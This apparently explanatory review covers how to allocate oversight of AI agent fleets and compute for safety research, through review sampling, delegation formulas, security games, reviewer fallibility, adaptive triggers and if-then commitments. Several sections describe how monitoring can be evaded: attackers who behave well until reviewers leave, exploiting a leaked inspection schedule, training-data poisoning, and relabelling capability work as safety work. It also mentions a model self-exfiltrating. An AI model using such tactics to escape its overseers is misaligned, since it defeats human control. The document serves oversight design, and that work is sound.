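Harmful actions are an extreme case of a yes-or-no question, because nearly every check finds no harm. At a failure rate of 0.2 percent, the three starting checks would find nothing 99.4 percent of the time. The estimated difficulty would then be zero, so the allocation of further checks would depend entirely on the allowance for uncertainty. A company that used this algorithm for oversight would need a large allowance, or far more starting checks.

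The company would also want to catch as many failures as possible, whereas Ye and colleagues minimise the squared error in each question's average. Suppose the company knows that fleet A fails 0.2 percent of the time and fleet B 0.8 percent, and has capacity for 300 checks. Putting 100 checks on A and 200 on B would measure both rates as accurately as possible and catch 1.8 failures on average. Putting all 300 on B would catch the most failures, 2.4 on average.

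Squared error also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, although underestimating fleet B's failures does the company more harm. Importance weights can direct more checks to a fleet that handles payments, for example, but the method still aims for an accurate average and doesn't count the benefit of stopping a particular payment. The survey method suits a company that is auditing its fleets to decide next quarter's plan. For daily review, the planner should value each check by the harm it is likely to prevent, plus a bonus for what the planner learns from it.

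### Deciding how much work to delegate

The company can also change how much work each fleet gets. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) treats this as a separate decision from the allocation of reviewers. Its main rule sets α, the share of each kind of work that an AI system may handle, which is different from both the number of outputs reviewers can check and the review budget.

The rule keeps the total burden of governing the delegated work as small as possible while still delivering enough correct work. If σ is the share of its work that a system gets right before anyone corrects it, then

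α = the smaller of a cap and (λ/2) × σ × √(σ(1 − σ))

The cap is higher for systems with better records. The planner uses the same λ for every kind of work and raises it until the delegated work meets the target. Engineers call this water-filling because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor until it reaches the right level.

Below the cap, the rule delegates most to systems that are right about 75 percent of the time. Fleet A is right 99.8 percent of the time and fleet B, at its worst, 99.2 percent, yet the rule gives B about twice as much work. This happens because Azevedo's measure of burden rises steeply as a system approaches perfection. He argues that reviewing very reliable work rarely finds errors, which is a good reason to review that work less, but not to assign the system less work.

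A simpler result in the same paper is more useful to the company. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors they look at, then

share of outputs to review ≥ (target − σ) / ((1 − σ) × *c*)

In Azevedo's example, a system is right 55 percent of the time, and reviewers catch 65 percent of the errors in the outputs they check. To reach the target of 80 percent accuracy, they have to check at least 85 percent of the outputs. If fleet B fails 0.8 percent of the time and the company will accept 0.1 percent, reviewers have to check everything and catch at least 87.5 percent of failures, which is the rate three teams achieve. If review is weaker than that, the company can't meet its target, and Azevedo advises delegating none of the work until the agents or the checks improve.

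He also warns that good review can hide a bad system, which he calls masking. With four teams reviewing it, fleet B produces 160 harmful actions but has only 10 incidents a month, the same number as an unreviewed fleet that produces 10 harmful actions. A manager who saw only the incidents might take the teams away. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that relied on corrected results gave systems 36 percent too much authority. The remedy is to record both what each agent did before anyone corrected it and what the company finally delivered.

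Azevedo's evidence comes mainly from simulations that share the assumptions of his formulas, so the close agreement between the two confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about real workplaces. He also analysed a reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items. His simulated reviewers always catch the same share of errors, and his agents never adapt to them. The main experiments do not compare water-filling with learning rules such as UCB.

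### When attackers can see where reviewers go

Attackers can easily exploit learning rules, since someone who behaves well on fleet B for 1,500 actions can expect the reviewer to leave. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning for such attackers with a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to an allocation of inspectors and an attacker observes it before choosing one target. Each target has four payoffs, because the defender and the attacker each have one for an attack on it when it is covered and another for an attack when it is not.

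Suppose the company has one investigator, who can watch one fleet a day and stops any attack there. An unstopped attack causes 4 incidents on fleet A or 8 on fleet B. The attacker gains one point per incident and loses 4 points if caught. If the investigator always watches fleet B, the attacker goes to fleet A and causes 4 incidents every time.

The company can do better by choosing the fleet at random each morning. If the investigator watches fleet B on a share *c* of days and fleet A on the rest, the attacker's average gains are

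attacking B: 8(1 − *c*) − 4*c*

attacking A: 4*c* − 4(1 − *c*)

These are equal when *c* is 60 percent. Slightly above that, the attacker prefers fleet A, where an attack does less damage. At 61 percent, the company suffers an average of 2.44 incidents per attack. The table compares this choice with others and shows what happens if the attacker actually values a successful attack on fleet B at 12 points.

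| Days on fleet B | Target if the attacker values B at 8 | Incidents per attack | Target if the attacker values B at 12 | Incidents per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A | 4 | A | 4 |
| 0% | B | 8 | B | 8 |
| 50% | B | 4 | B | 4 |
| 61% | A | **2.44** | B | 3.12 |
| 67% | A | 2.67 | Either | **2.67** |

Watching fleet B on two days out of three limits the average damage to 2.67 incidents wherever the attacker goes, and the company can work out that split from its own losses alone. Tailoring the split to the attacker reduces the average damage by 0.23 incidents per attack if the company has judged the attacker's payoffs correctly, but increases it by 0.45 if the attacker really values fleet B at 12. The company should therefore tailor the split only if it is more than two-thirds sure of its estimate.

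The attacker may know the percentages but must not know which fleet the investigator is watching today. If the daily choice leaks, the attacker always targets the other fleet, and at 61 percent the average damage rises to 5.56 incidents, which is worse than always watching fleet B.

Increasing the penalty can help more than improving how inspections are split between the fleets. If an attacker lost 6 points instead of 4 when caught, watching fleet B on 58 percent of days would make attacks on both fleets unprofitable, and a rational attacker would stop. But the company has to keep inspecting after the attacks stop. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" that arises when inspectors decide each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. Heavier penalties then lead to fewer inspections, while the rate of misconduct stays the same. Inspectors check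 less when they expect to find little, and misconduct returns until inspecting is just worthwhile again.

Kim and colleagues note that the US Federal Air Marshals, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have all used security games to schedule patrols. Their paper proposes using these games for AI but reports no experiments. One suggested use is catching contributors who corrupt training data, since about 250 bad examples can be enough even in a very large data set. Estimating the payoffs for this use would mean working out how much harm each corrupted example does while contributors collude and the data change. The approach also assumes that the attacker sees the whole inspection policy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker seldom would, but they treat the assumption as a precaution, since a policy that works against a well-informed attacker should also work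 against one who knows less.

The company's investigator covers a whole fleet at once, however many people attack it, but reviewers who read agents' actions one at a time cannot. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies the reviewers' kind of problem, in which an auditor chooses a probability of checking each report and several agents respond. Security games usually assume that the work of inspection does not grow with the number of attackers, so they can underestimate how much review is needed when thousands of agents act at the same time.

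### What human reviewers miss

These calculations assume that a reviewer who looks at a harmful action has a fixed chance of noticing it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human overseers can overlook errors, fail to intervene when they see them, and introduce their own mistakes and biases. The worst arrangement makes reviewers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it, which creates an illusion of control.

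Rare failures are especially hard to spot. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images resembling X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. At most one in 125 of the actions Fleet B's reviewers see would be harmful. Fatigue makes this worse. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth found that people watching a dial for occasional irregular jumps missed more of them after the first half hour.

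Reviewers may also accept a machine's answer because it is usually right, a tendency called automation bias. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that trust grows with every satisfactory result, while severe failures are too rare to correct it. They recommend that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words and be made to stop and think before approving high-impact actions. These steps take time, so the same staff can check fewer actions.

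Suppose one team has 400 hours a month to review fleet B's 20,000 actions, or 72 seconds for each. If a careful check takes five minutes and catches 90 percent of failures, the team can check 24 percent of the actions carefully and catch about 22 percent of all failures. Skimming every action is better only if it catches more than 22 percent. If it catches less, the company has a record that somebody reviewed every action, but it would stop more harm by checking about a quarter of them carefully and leaving the rest unread. Planting known failures among the actions would show whether skimming catches enough, and would also make failures less rare for reviewers.

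### Choosing which cases a person should see

The team catches far more failures if it can identify which actions most need the five-minute check. If the most suspicious 24 percent of actions contain 80 percent of the failures, checking those carefully will catch 72 percent of all failures.

AI systems vary in how well they support this kind of sorting, as Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *READY or Not*, which tested 16 systems on 750 medical audits. In each audit, an agent read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether a scan had been followed by kidney injury, and stated its confidence. Among rules for sending audits to a clinician, the researchers looked for the cheapest one that met a reliability target, then tested it on cases they had not used to choose it.

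Working alone, GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate than Sonnet 5, getting 72.8 percent of cases right compared with 72.5 percent. But to qualify at a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2 percent of its audits, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent. A hospital with enough clinicians to review 300 of every 1,000 audits could therefore use Sonnet 5 at that target but not GPT-5.4.

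Both shares look high for such a small improvement. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, randomly reviewing 13 percent of Sonnet 5's audits would raise its average to 76 percent. But a rule qualifies only if the fresh cases support the target statistically, so its average has to be higher than 76 percent, and much of the extra review is probably needed to provide that margin. If so, testing on more cases would reduce the review needed. The target is modest, since it allows almost one audit in four to fail.

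Reviewers also have to decide when to check a long task. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error typically occurred 18 percent of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. In 88 percent of the cases where earlier evidence contradicted the error, no agent acted on that evidence. A short human check of the plan and its early assumptions may therefore prevent more failures than a long check of the finished work, although the study did not test human reviewers.

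If people check only suspicious actions, nobody sees the failures that look normal, which is the same problem as with the unchecked fleet. The company could spend a tenth of the team's 4,800 careful checks on actions picked at random from the rest. If fleet B produces 160 harmful actions a month, those 480 checks would find about one, while the same time spent on suspicious actions would find up to 12. But the random checks are the company's only way to tell whether the suspicious group still contains 80 percent of the failures, and even with them, at one find a month, it would need many months to notice a change.

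## How should compute be divided before anyone knows how well safety research works?

A laboratory has to give safety research some share of its chips even though nobody has measured how much that research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Any increase in that share takes chips away from serving customers or from research on stronger models.

### What laboratories spend and what others propose

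Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July 2026. The estimate appears in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how laboratories allocate compute. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the safety share was 12 percent for research that AI carried out itself. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* likewise gives a range of 6 to 12 percent, depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes the 12 percent to be AI-led work's share of all research compute.

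Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that was research, safety's 6 percent of research compute was a little over 4 percent of the total. The share was smaller if free users and internal work used much of the 73 percent.

Commitments and proposals have measured safety's share against other totals. Gan lists two early examples. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on controlling superintelligent AI. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project's minimum of 25 percent is a share of all compute, but only compute that companies use for research they publish or donate to outside safety groups counts toward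 it.

| Figure | Share for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in 2026 | 6% | Research compute |
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by then, over four years |
| Bengio and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | At least a third | Research budgets, including ethical use |
| AI Futures Project, first step | 5% | All compute |
| AI Futures Project, later step | 25% | All compute |

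Anthropic would have to raise its safety share roughly sixfold to reach the 25 percent floor. The project would start at 5 percent, which it considers low enough to be harmless even if companies in effect spent that whole share on capability. The project does not base the 25 percent on any measured return on safety research.

### From compute to the risk of catastrophe

Gan's model tries to connect such shares to risk. It covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 over this period. At every moment the laboratory divides its compute into a share *x* for capability research, a share *s* for safety research and a share *i* for customers:

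*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

Capability grows faster with more research compute and with better models to do the research:

growth of *F* per month = φ(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

Here *K* is the laboratory's total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ(*F*) is how productive a model of capability *F* is at research. φ rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress at a given date and capability by only 29 percent. The laboratory would then finish in 22.1 months, compared with 18 at full speed.

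Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge *S*:

growth of *S* per month = σ × (½ + ½√(*s* / 5%))

σ is safety productivity, which the baseline sets at 0.086. Half of the learning at the reference share of 5 percent needs no dedicated compute, since a laboratory also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

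Knowledge then reduces the hazard:

hazard = (*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × growth of *F*) × e^(−*S*)

The term *h* is the hazard from having a model of that capability in use for a month, and *k* is the hazard from each step up in capability. A year of safety research at the reference share adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts every later hazard by 64 percent. If the hazards over the whole period add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

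The inputs to these equations are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, which offered them as examples and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. He bases safety productivity on the project's judgement that a regime of outside risk assessments could reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent.

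To turn that judgement into a value for σ, he treats the regime as a 12-month pause during which safety research continues. This may attribute too much of the risk reduction to safety research, because the project expects its regime to reduce risk partly by getting companies to withdraw misaligned models and use safer designs, and neither needs a year of research.

### What 11.5 percent of customers' services buys

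The model limits how much customers may lose. It measures the value of their services by the square root of the compute they receive, adjusted for the quality of the AI model, so the last chip is worth half as much to them as the average one. In the main case, a regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If capability research keeps its 50 percent of compute, customers' share can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent and safety's share can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent. Learning then speeds up by 36 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

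Spending the same budget early reduces the risk further. Gan's best plan of this kind starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, at about month 15 of 18.

| Plan, with capability research at 50% | Risk if full speed means 75% | Risk if full speed means 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stays at 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Safety stays at 14.8% | 57.7% | 16.3% |
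| Safety spending comes early | 51.0% | 13.8% |

Putting compute into safety early takes little away from customers, because the laboratory has fewer chips then and its models are worse. It also protects more, because three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability scale, after most of the knowledge has been gained. A much simpler plan, which puts 25.8 percent of compute into safety for about the first year and 5 percent after that, gets most of the benefit and lowers the risk to 52.1 percent.

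The risk levels depend heavily on the assumed inputs. The early plan leaves a risk of 51 percent if the pause would have reduced the risk to 40 percent, as assumed. It leaves 43 percent if the pause would have reduced the risk to 30 percent, and 58 percent if only to 50. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, with the same full-speed risk, the early plan's risk falls from 51 to 25 percent.

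The case for early spending also assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. The AI Futures Project considers time late in the takeoff much more valuable, partly because smarter AI systems could help with the research by then. In Gan's model, productivity would have to rise more than 3.2-fold over the period for safety's share to grow relative to customers' share, and even that might not be enough. His variant with rising productivity raises it at most threefold, so it could not have reversed the result. If researchers can learn little about dangerous models until such models exist, the early plan spends most of its budget too soon.

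Some economic growth models also favour spending later. Gan notes that in work by Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), a society shifts resources towards safety as it grows richer, because extra consumption then matters less to it. His own model gives services the same weight at every date and, in its baseline, ends the danger when takeoff ends, both of which favour acting early.

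### Should customers or capability research pay?

Chips reassigned to safety do the same work whether they come from capability research or from customers, but taking them from capability research also slows progress in capabilities. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also keeps the laboratory at each dangerous level for longer. With the baseline inputs, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, and taking a percentage point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking one from customers. The longer exposure would outweigh the extra knowledge if safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as assumed.

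Slowing research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips freed from capability research when takeoff ends. How much the delay in chips hurts them depends on how many of those chips they could use.

| Source of one more point for safety | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
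| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

Taking compute from customers sacrifices less in the second row's case, and taking it from capability research sacrifices less in the third row's. The two options sacrifice the same amount if customers end up with 63.5 percent of compute after takeoff. Anthropic's stock-market filing supports both possibilities. It describes the company's compute as a single pool that can move between uses, and demand as exceeding supply, but also warns that the company could be left with infrastructure that does not suit its needs.

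A laboratory's current compute split can show where extra safety compute should come from, without a forecast of future demand. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, each percentage point taken from it delays progress so little that research is the better source, however many chips customers could use. Anthropic's figure is at least 73 percent, so Gan concludes that on those accounts the extra compute should come from capability research. But that figure includes compute for free users and internal work, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

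The answer is more sensitive to the formula for the value of services. With a fourth root instead of the square root, extra compute loses its value to customers faster, and the chips should come from research in both cases. With a power of three quarters, they should come from customers in both. Short-run estimates of demand for language models imply that the value falls quickly, which favours taking the chips from research, but customers may respond differently over several years.

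At the baseline budget, this argument is mostly about fairness and cost, because allowing cuts to research lowers the risk under the early plan by at most 0.9 points. The source of the compute matters more for a laboratory that starts with 65 percent of its compute in research. Cutting research there could lower the risk by 8.5 points if customers could not use the freed chips.

### One rule for thirteen technologies

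All these results assume that the regulator knows how safety research works. Gan drops that assumption, describes 13 possible safety technologies, and looks for one fixed split of compute to use in all of them. In some, safety research is a quarter, half, or one and a half times as productive as in the baseline. In others, productivity rises as models improve, older knowledge protects less against newer models, safety research gains from the laboratory's growing stock of chips, or danger continues after takeoff. Some have capability spillover, where safety research also makes models more capable. Three combine several changes.

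He tests 11,804 constant splits, spaced half a percentage point apart, and picks the one with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how many percentage points more risk a split carries than the best feasible split for a given technology. If customers can use all the freed chips, the chosen split gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers.

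| Safety technology | Risk at full speed | Risk under the fixed rule | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Research a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| Research 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| Knowledge protects less against stronger models | 87.4% | 77.1% | 0 |
| Danger continues after takeoff | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |
| Spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
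| Spillover, and research gains from growing compute | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

In the ten technologies without spillover, the regret never exceeds 0.28 points, even with service budgets three or six times as large and whether or not customers can use the freed chips. So it seems a regulator hardly needs to know how productive safety research is.

The result is narrower than it looks, because the regulator has already fixed how much customers may lose. If research stays at 50 percent, more safety compute always lowers the risk in these technologies, so it is best to use as much as the budget allows, whether it works well or badly. The only remaining choice is whether to cut capability research as well, and the answer barely changes across the technologies tested.

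The productivity of safety research matters much more to a regulator who still has to set the budget. The same loss of services brings a reduction of 20 points if the research is 1.5 times as productive as assumed, but only about 1 point if it is a quarter as productive. A regulator might well accept that loss in the first case and refuse it in the second.

The test also leaves out gains from better timing, because the fixed rule and the informed choices both keep shares constant. With the baseline technology, spending early lowers the risk by about 7 points compared with the fixed rule, which is more than the largest regret in the table. Even the early plan may not be the best, because it can change shares only at 11 set points and Gan's search is not guaranteed to find the best such plan.

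### Why spillover is worth knowing about

Spillover changes the tradeoff between safety and capability research because safety research also advances capability. In Gan's spillover cases, five chips doing safety research advance capability as much as one chip doing capability research. The AI Futures Project assumed the same ratio when it modelled its floors, so 25 percent of compute for safety counted as an extra 5 percent for capability.

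The fixed rule moves 9.5 points from customers to safety. With spillover, this speeds up capability about as much as 1.9 extra points of research would, so takeoff ends about six days sooner. Customers then get better models and the freed chips sooner, which restores about 4 percent of their services, or a third of the budget. A regulator who knew about the spillover in advance could use that third for still more safety research. Otherwise, the regulator has to choose a rule that stays within the budget even if there is no spillover, so that third goes unused.

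A free, perfect test for spillover would therefore reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while a test for weak productivity would not reduce it. A real test would cost something and could be wrong, and Gan does not calculate how much a regulator should pay for one.

Most of the regret is a missed opportunity, since spillover raises the risk under the fixed rule only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. An informed regulator does better with spillover than without it, because the model limits how much service customers can lose and faster progress restores some of it. The AI Futures Project wants to limit the pace of progress, so spillover works against that goal. It would raise the safety floor above 5 percent only once the research was producing safety without too much capability. If they learned that spillover is large, Gan's regulator would increase safety compute, while the project's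 regulator might hold it down.

### Low regret with a 99 percent risk

When danger continues after takeoff, the fixed rule has zero regret because no other split within the regulator's budget does better, but it still leaves a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe. A laboratory with a fixed limit on risk would reject all of these splits and have to consider a larger budget or slower development.

Counting in percentage points also hides differences between rules when the risk is close to 100 percent. Here the fixed rule raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 130, which is a large improvement in the odds but reduces the risk by less than one percentage point. Gan acknowledges that measuring regret by hazard could rank the rules differently in such cases.

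### How large should the budget be?

Increasing the service budget changes the risk more than learning about the technology does. The table gives the risk under the best plans Gan found when shares can change during takeoff.

| Services customers may lose | Only customers pay | Research may pay too, customers can use the freed chips | Research may pay too, customers cannot use them |
|---|---|---|---|
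| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With a large budget, some of the chips should come from capability research in both cases, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. The model minimises risk within a given budget but includes no value for a point of risk, so it cannot determine which row to choose.

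Charles Jones takes up that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Gan describes this line of work as weighing safety against consumption, so the amount to spend is a result of the analysis, not an input. Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. The question of how much to spend comes before the one about customers and capability research. Productivity hardly affected the fixed rule, but it would be central to answering Jones's question.

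### When laboratories compete

The allocation model has one laboratory, which obeys its regulator. It represents rivals only through a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, starts from the rivalry between firms. In Gan's summary, each firm chooses once how to divide its resources between speed and safety, and dividing the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. That model has no customers whose chips could go to safety, so any extra resources for safety must come from speed.

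In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), competition also weakens the effect of a safety floor. Three laboratories race for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. They finish takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A rule that makes each of them put 25 percent of compute into safety lowers the risk to 53.6 percent. The allocation model's equations give a risk of about 46 percent for the same safety share when research is held at 50 percent. The difference suggests the laboratories respond to the added safety by going faster.

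Limiting speed does far more in the racing model. If a rule held all three laboratories to the research share that was best for them together, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. A laboratory that adopted this share alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partway.

These figures depend on how strongly the prize attracts the laboratories. Gan sets that strength so that the laboratories choose to put 50 percent of compute into research. No strength produces that choice if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. A 69-month takeoff would also require foreign rivals to slow down, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped.

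The project's floors limit speed as well as raising safety, because they leave only 5 percent of compute for capability research. In the allocation model's equations, meeting both floors exactly lengthens takeoff to about 33 months and reduces the risk from 75 to about 12 percent, but misses the 12-month deadline by three months. With the spillover the project assumes, takeoff lasts about 28 months, which meets the deadline, but the risk is about 19 percent. Most of the protection comes from the cut in capability research, so the floors would protect much less if companies could pass off capability research as safety research.

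### What counts as safety research?

Soni reported that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when that work served safety and capability equally. Suppose that a laboratory spends 6 percent of its research compute on work mainly about safety and another 10 percent on work that serves both aims equally. It could report its safety share as 6 percent or 16 percent, depending on how it counted the shared work.

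Outsiders cannot work out the safety share from published papers. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that laboratories rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. A count of papers would therefore overstate the safety share, because it would include much of the safety work but little of the capability work.

False labels could do more harm than not knowing the technology. Gan's exercise assumes that auditors can see how the laboratory uses its compute. Suppose the laboratory follows the fixed rule on paper, but uses the 9.5 extra points in its safety budget for capability research. It then has 59.5 percent of its compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety. Under the model's equations, the risk is about 77 percent, compared with 58 percent if the laboratory had used the same chips honestly. That 19-point difference is more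 than three times the largest regret in the exercise, and customers would have given up compute for nothing.

Making companies publish their safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would discourage mislabelling but could make the research less useful for safety. A company that has to publish all the code behind an experiment may avoid using its newest models and methods, and the results may then be less relevant to the systems that matter most. The project would therefore let companies withhold some details, such as a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. Each exception makes it easier to hide capability research, though the auditors would see the full records and could require companies to publish any capability gains.

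The project's suggested alternative is to keep the research private and have auditors estimate how much the company would gain by using the results in its best models. The safety floor would then depend on that estimate. Such audits would be harder to do well than checking that a company has published its code, but they would begin to measure spillover, which no laboratory has yet reported.

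## When should a plan be fixed, and when should it adapt?

A laboratory that measured spillover could use the result only if it could still change how it divides its compute. In the same way, measuring fleet B's failure rate helps the company only if its review teams can move afterwards. Recourse is a later decision that the planner can change once some of the uncertainty has gone. In a two-stage problem, the planner chooses a plan *x*, learns which scenario *s* is true, and then chooses again:

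minimise over *x*: average loss before learning + Σ *p*(*s*) × smallest later loss that *x* still allows in *s*

A first step can be worth taking because it keeps good second steps available, even if it is not the best step for the first month.

### What is it worth to know fleet B's failure rate?

Suppose the company thinks fleet B is equally likely to produce 10, 40 or 160 harmful actions a month. If it has to keep one split, the even split is best, with an average of 13.75 incidents a month. If it knew the true number, it could choose the best split for that number, and the average would be (5 + 10 + 20) / 3, or 11.67. The difference of 2.08 incidents a month is the value of perfect information, and no study of the failure rate can lower the average by more than that.

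Measuring the rate also leads to more incidents in the short term. If the company takes one team off review for a month to do it, the best it can do with the other five is to put two on A and three on B, which leads to an average of 18.75 incidents. The study therefore adds 5 incidents, and perfect information would prevent that many in about 2.4 months.

A real study would give a noisy answer, and the payback would take longer.

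| What the study provides | Average incidents a month afterwards | Saving a month | Months to pay back 5 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rate | 11.67 | 2.08 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 checked actions | 12.14 | 1.61 | 3.1 |
| 200 checked actions | 12.83 | 0.92 | 5.5 |

With 200 checks, the company's best policy is to keep the even split if it finds no failures and send a fourth team to fleet B if it finds any. If B produces only 40, the company will still find at least one failure a third of the time and move the team needlessly.

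The study may take too long to be worth doing. If the company replaces its models every three months and the study takes the first month, perfect information saves only 4.2 incidents in the remaining two months, which is too few to justify the study. A model update can also make the answer obsolete. If the chance of that is more than about 29 percent each month, the study is not worth doing on average.

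Ordinary review already gives the company a good idea of how often fleet B fails, so a separate study is useful mainly when the company is unsure how many failures its reviewers catch.

The company must also be able to act on what it learns. If reviewers need a year to learn how fleet B works, knowing its failure rate won't prevent any incidents this year. The company could keep one team idle as a reserve, but that would add 5 incidents a month and prevent at most 2.08. Training working teams to handle both fleets keeps the plan flexible with fewer incidents, provided they still catch about as many failures.

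### Signposts and triggers

An adaptive plan specifies in advance which quantities the planner will monitor, called signposts, and the values at which prepared steps will begin, called triggers. In 2013 the water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues combined these ideas in Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Planners using this method work out the conditions under which each plan would stop meeting its goals, then map which other plans they could still switch to at that point. The method suits flood defences because planners can measure the sea's level even though they don't know how fast it will rise.

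The company could draw up such a map for a tolerance of 20 incidents a month. Suppose fleet B's harmful actions are growing by 10 percent a month. The trigger has to come before the plan fails, because each step takes time.

| Plan in force | Stays within 20 incidents until B produces | Next step | Time needed | Start when B produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 120 | Train a team from A and move it to B | 3 months | 90 |
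| Two teams on A, four on B | 160 | Halve B's work | 1 month | 145 |
| Two on A, four on B, half the work | 320, counted at full volume | Switch B off | None | 320 |

A company that wanted the fewest incidents would move the team when B reached 80, but one that only needs to stay within its tolerance can wait. If harmful actions grew by 20 percent a month instead, it would have to start training when B reached 69. If a model update made them jump overnight, no early trigger would help, so the plan needs at least one step the company can take immediately.

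Triggers based on samples will sometimes be wrong. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of fleet B's actions each month, and the company moves a team if they find five or more failures. If B produces 160 failures, the trigger fails to go off in 10 percent of months. If B produces 40, the trigger gives a false alarm in 5 percent of months, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is nearly 50 percent.

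The company could wait for two alarms in a row, which would cut the chance of a mistaken move to about 3 percent a year. But it would then take an average of 2.3 months, instead of 1.1, to notice that B produces 160, and the delay would lead to about six extra incidents. A mistaken move adds only 2.5 incidents a month until the company reverses it, so acting on a single alarm is better here.

Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms also damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Keeping signposts up to date also takes staff and money. Mengesha warns that without these resources, monitoring decays into periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

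### If-then commitments

AI developers have built triggers into their safety frameworks in the form of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability, the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place before continuing work or selling the model. People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on how to respond to it.

OpenAI used such a trigger in August 2026. Under its framework, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, the company decided that its unreleased model Astra might meet that standard. It then extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools, according to its report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the Critical rating only on 1 September,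 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Acting before the rating was confirmed gave the company more than three weeks of extra protection, at the risk of adding safeguards it did not need.

OpenAI also has a trigger for pausing an activity at short notice. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An unresolved dispute therefore leads to a pause, whereas in many organisations work continues until somebody proves there is a problem.

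Mengesha credits the frameworks with clear internal triggers but criticises their narrow scope. Each covers one company and handles hazards such as cyberattacks and biological weapons separately. He finds no explicit trigger for cases such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and governments would file their triggers, planned responses and the resources behind them. Those that failed to act when a trigger was met could forfeit a bond. Nobody has tried this yet, and he expects companies to resist because written triggers limit what managers can do under competitive pressure.

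### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed course in 2026

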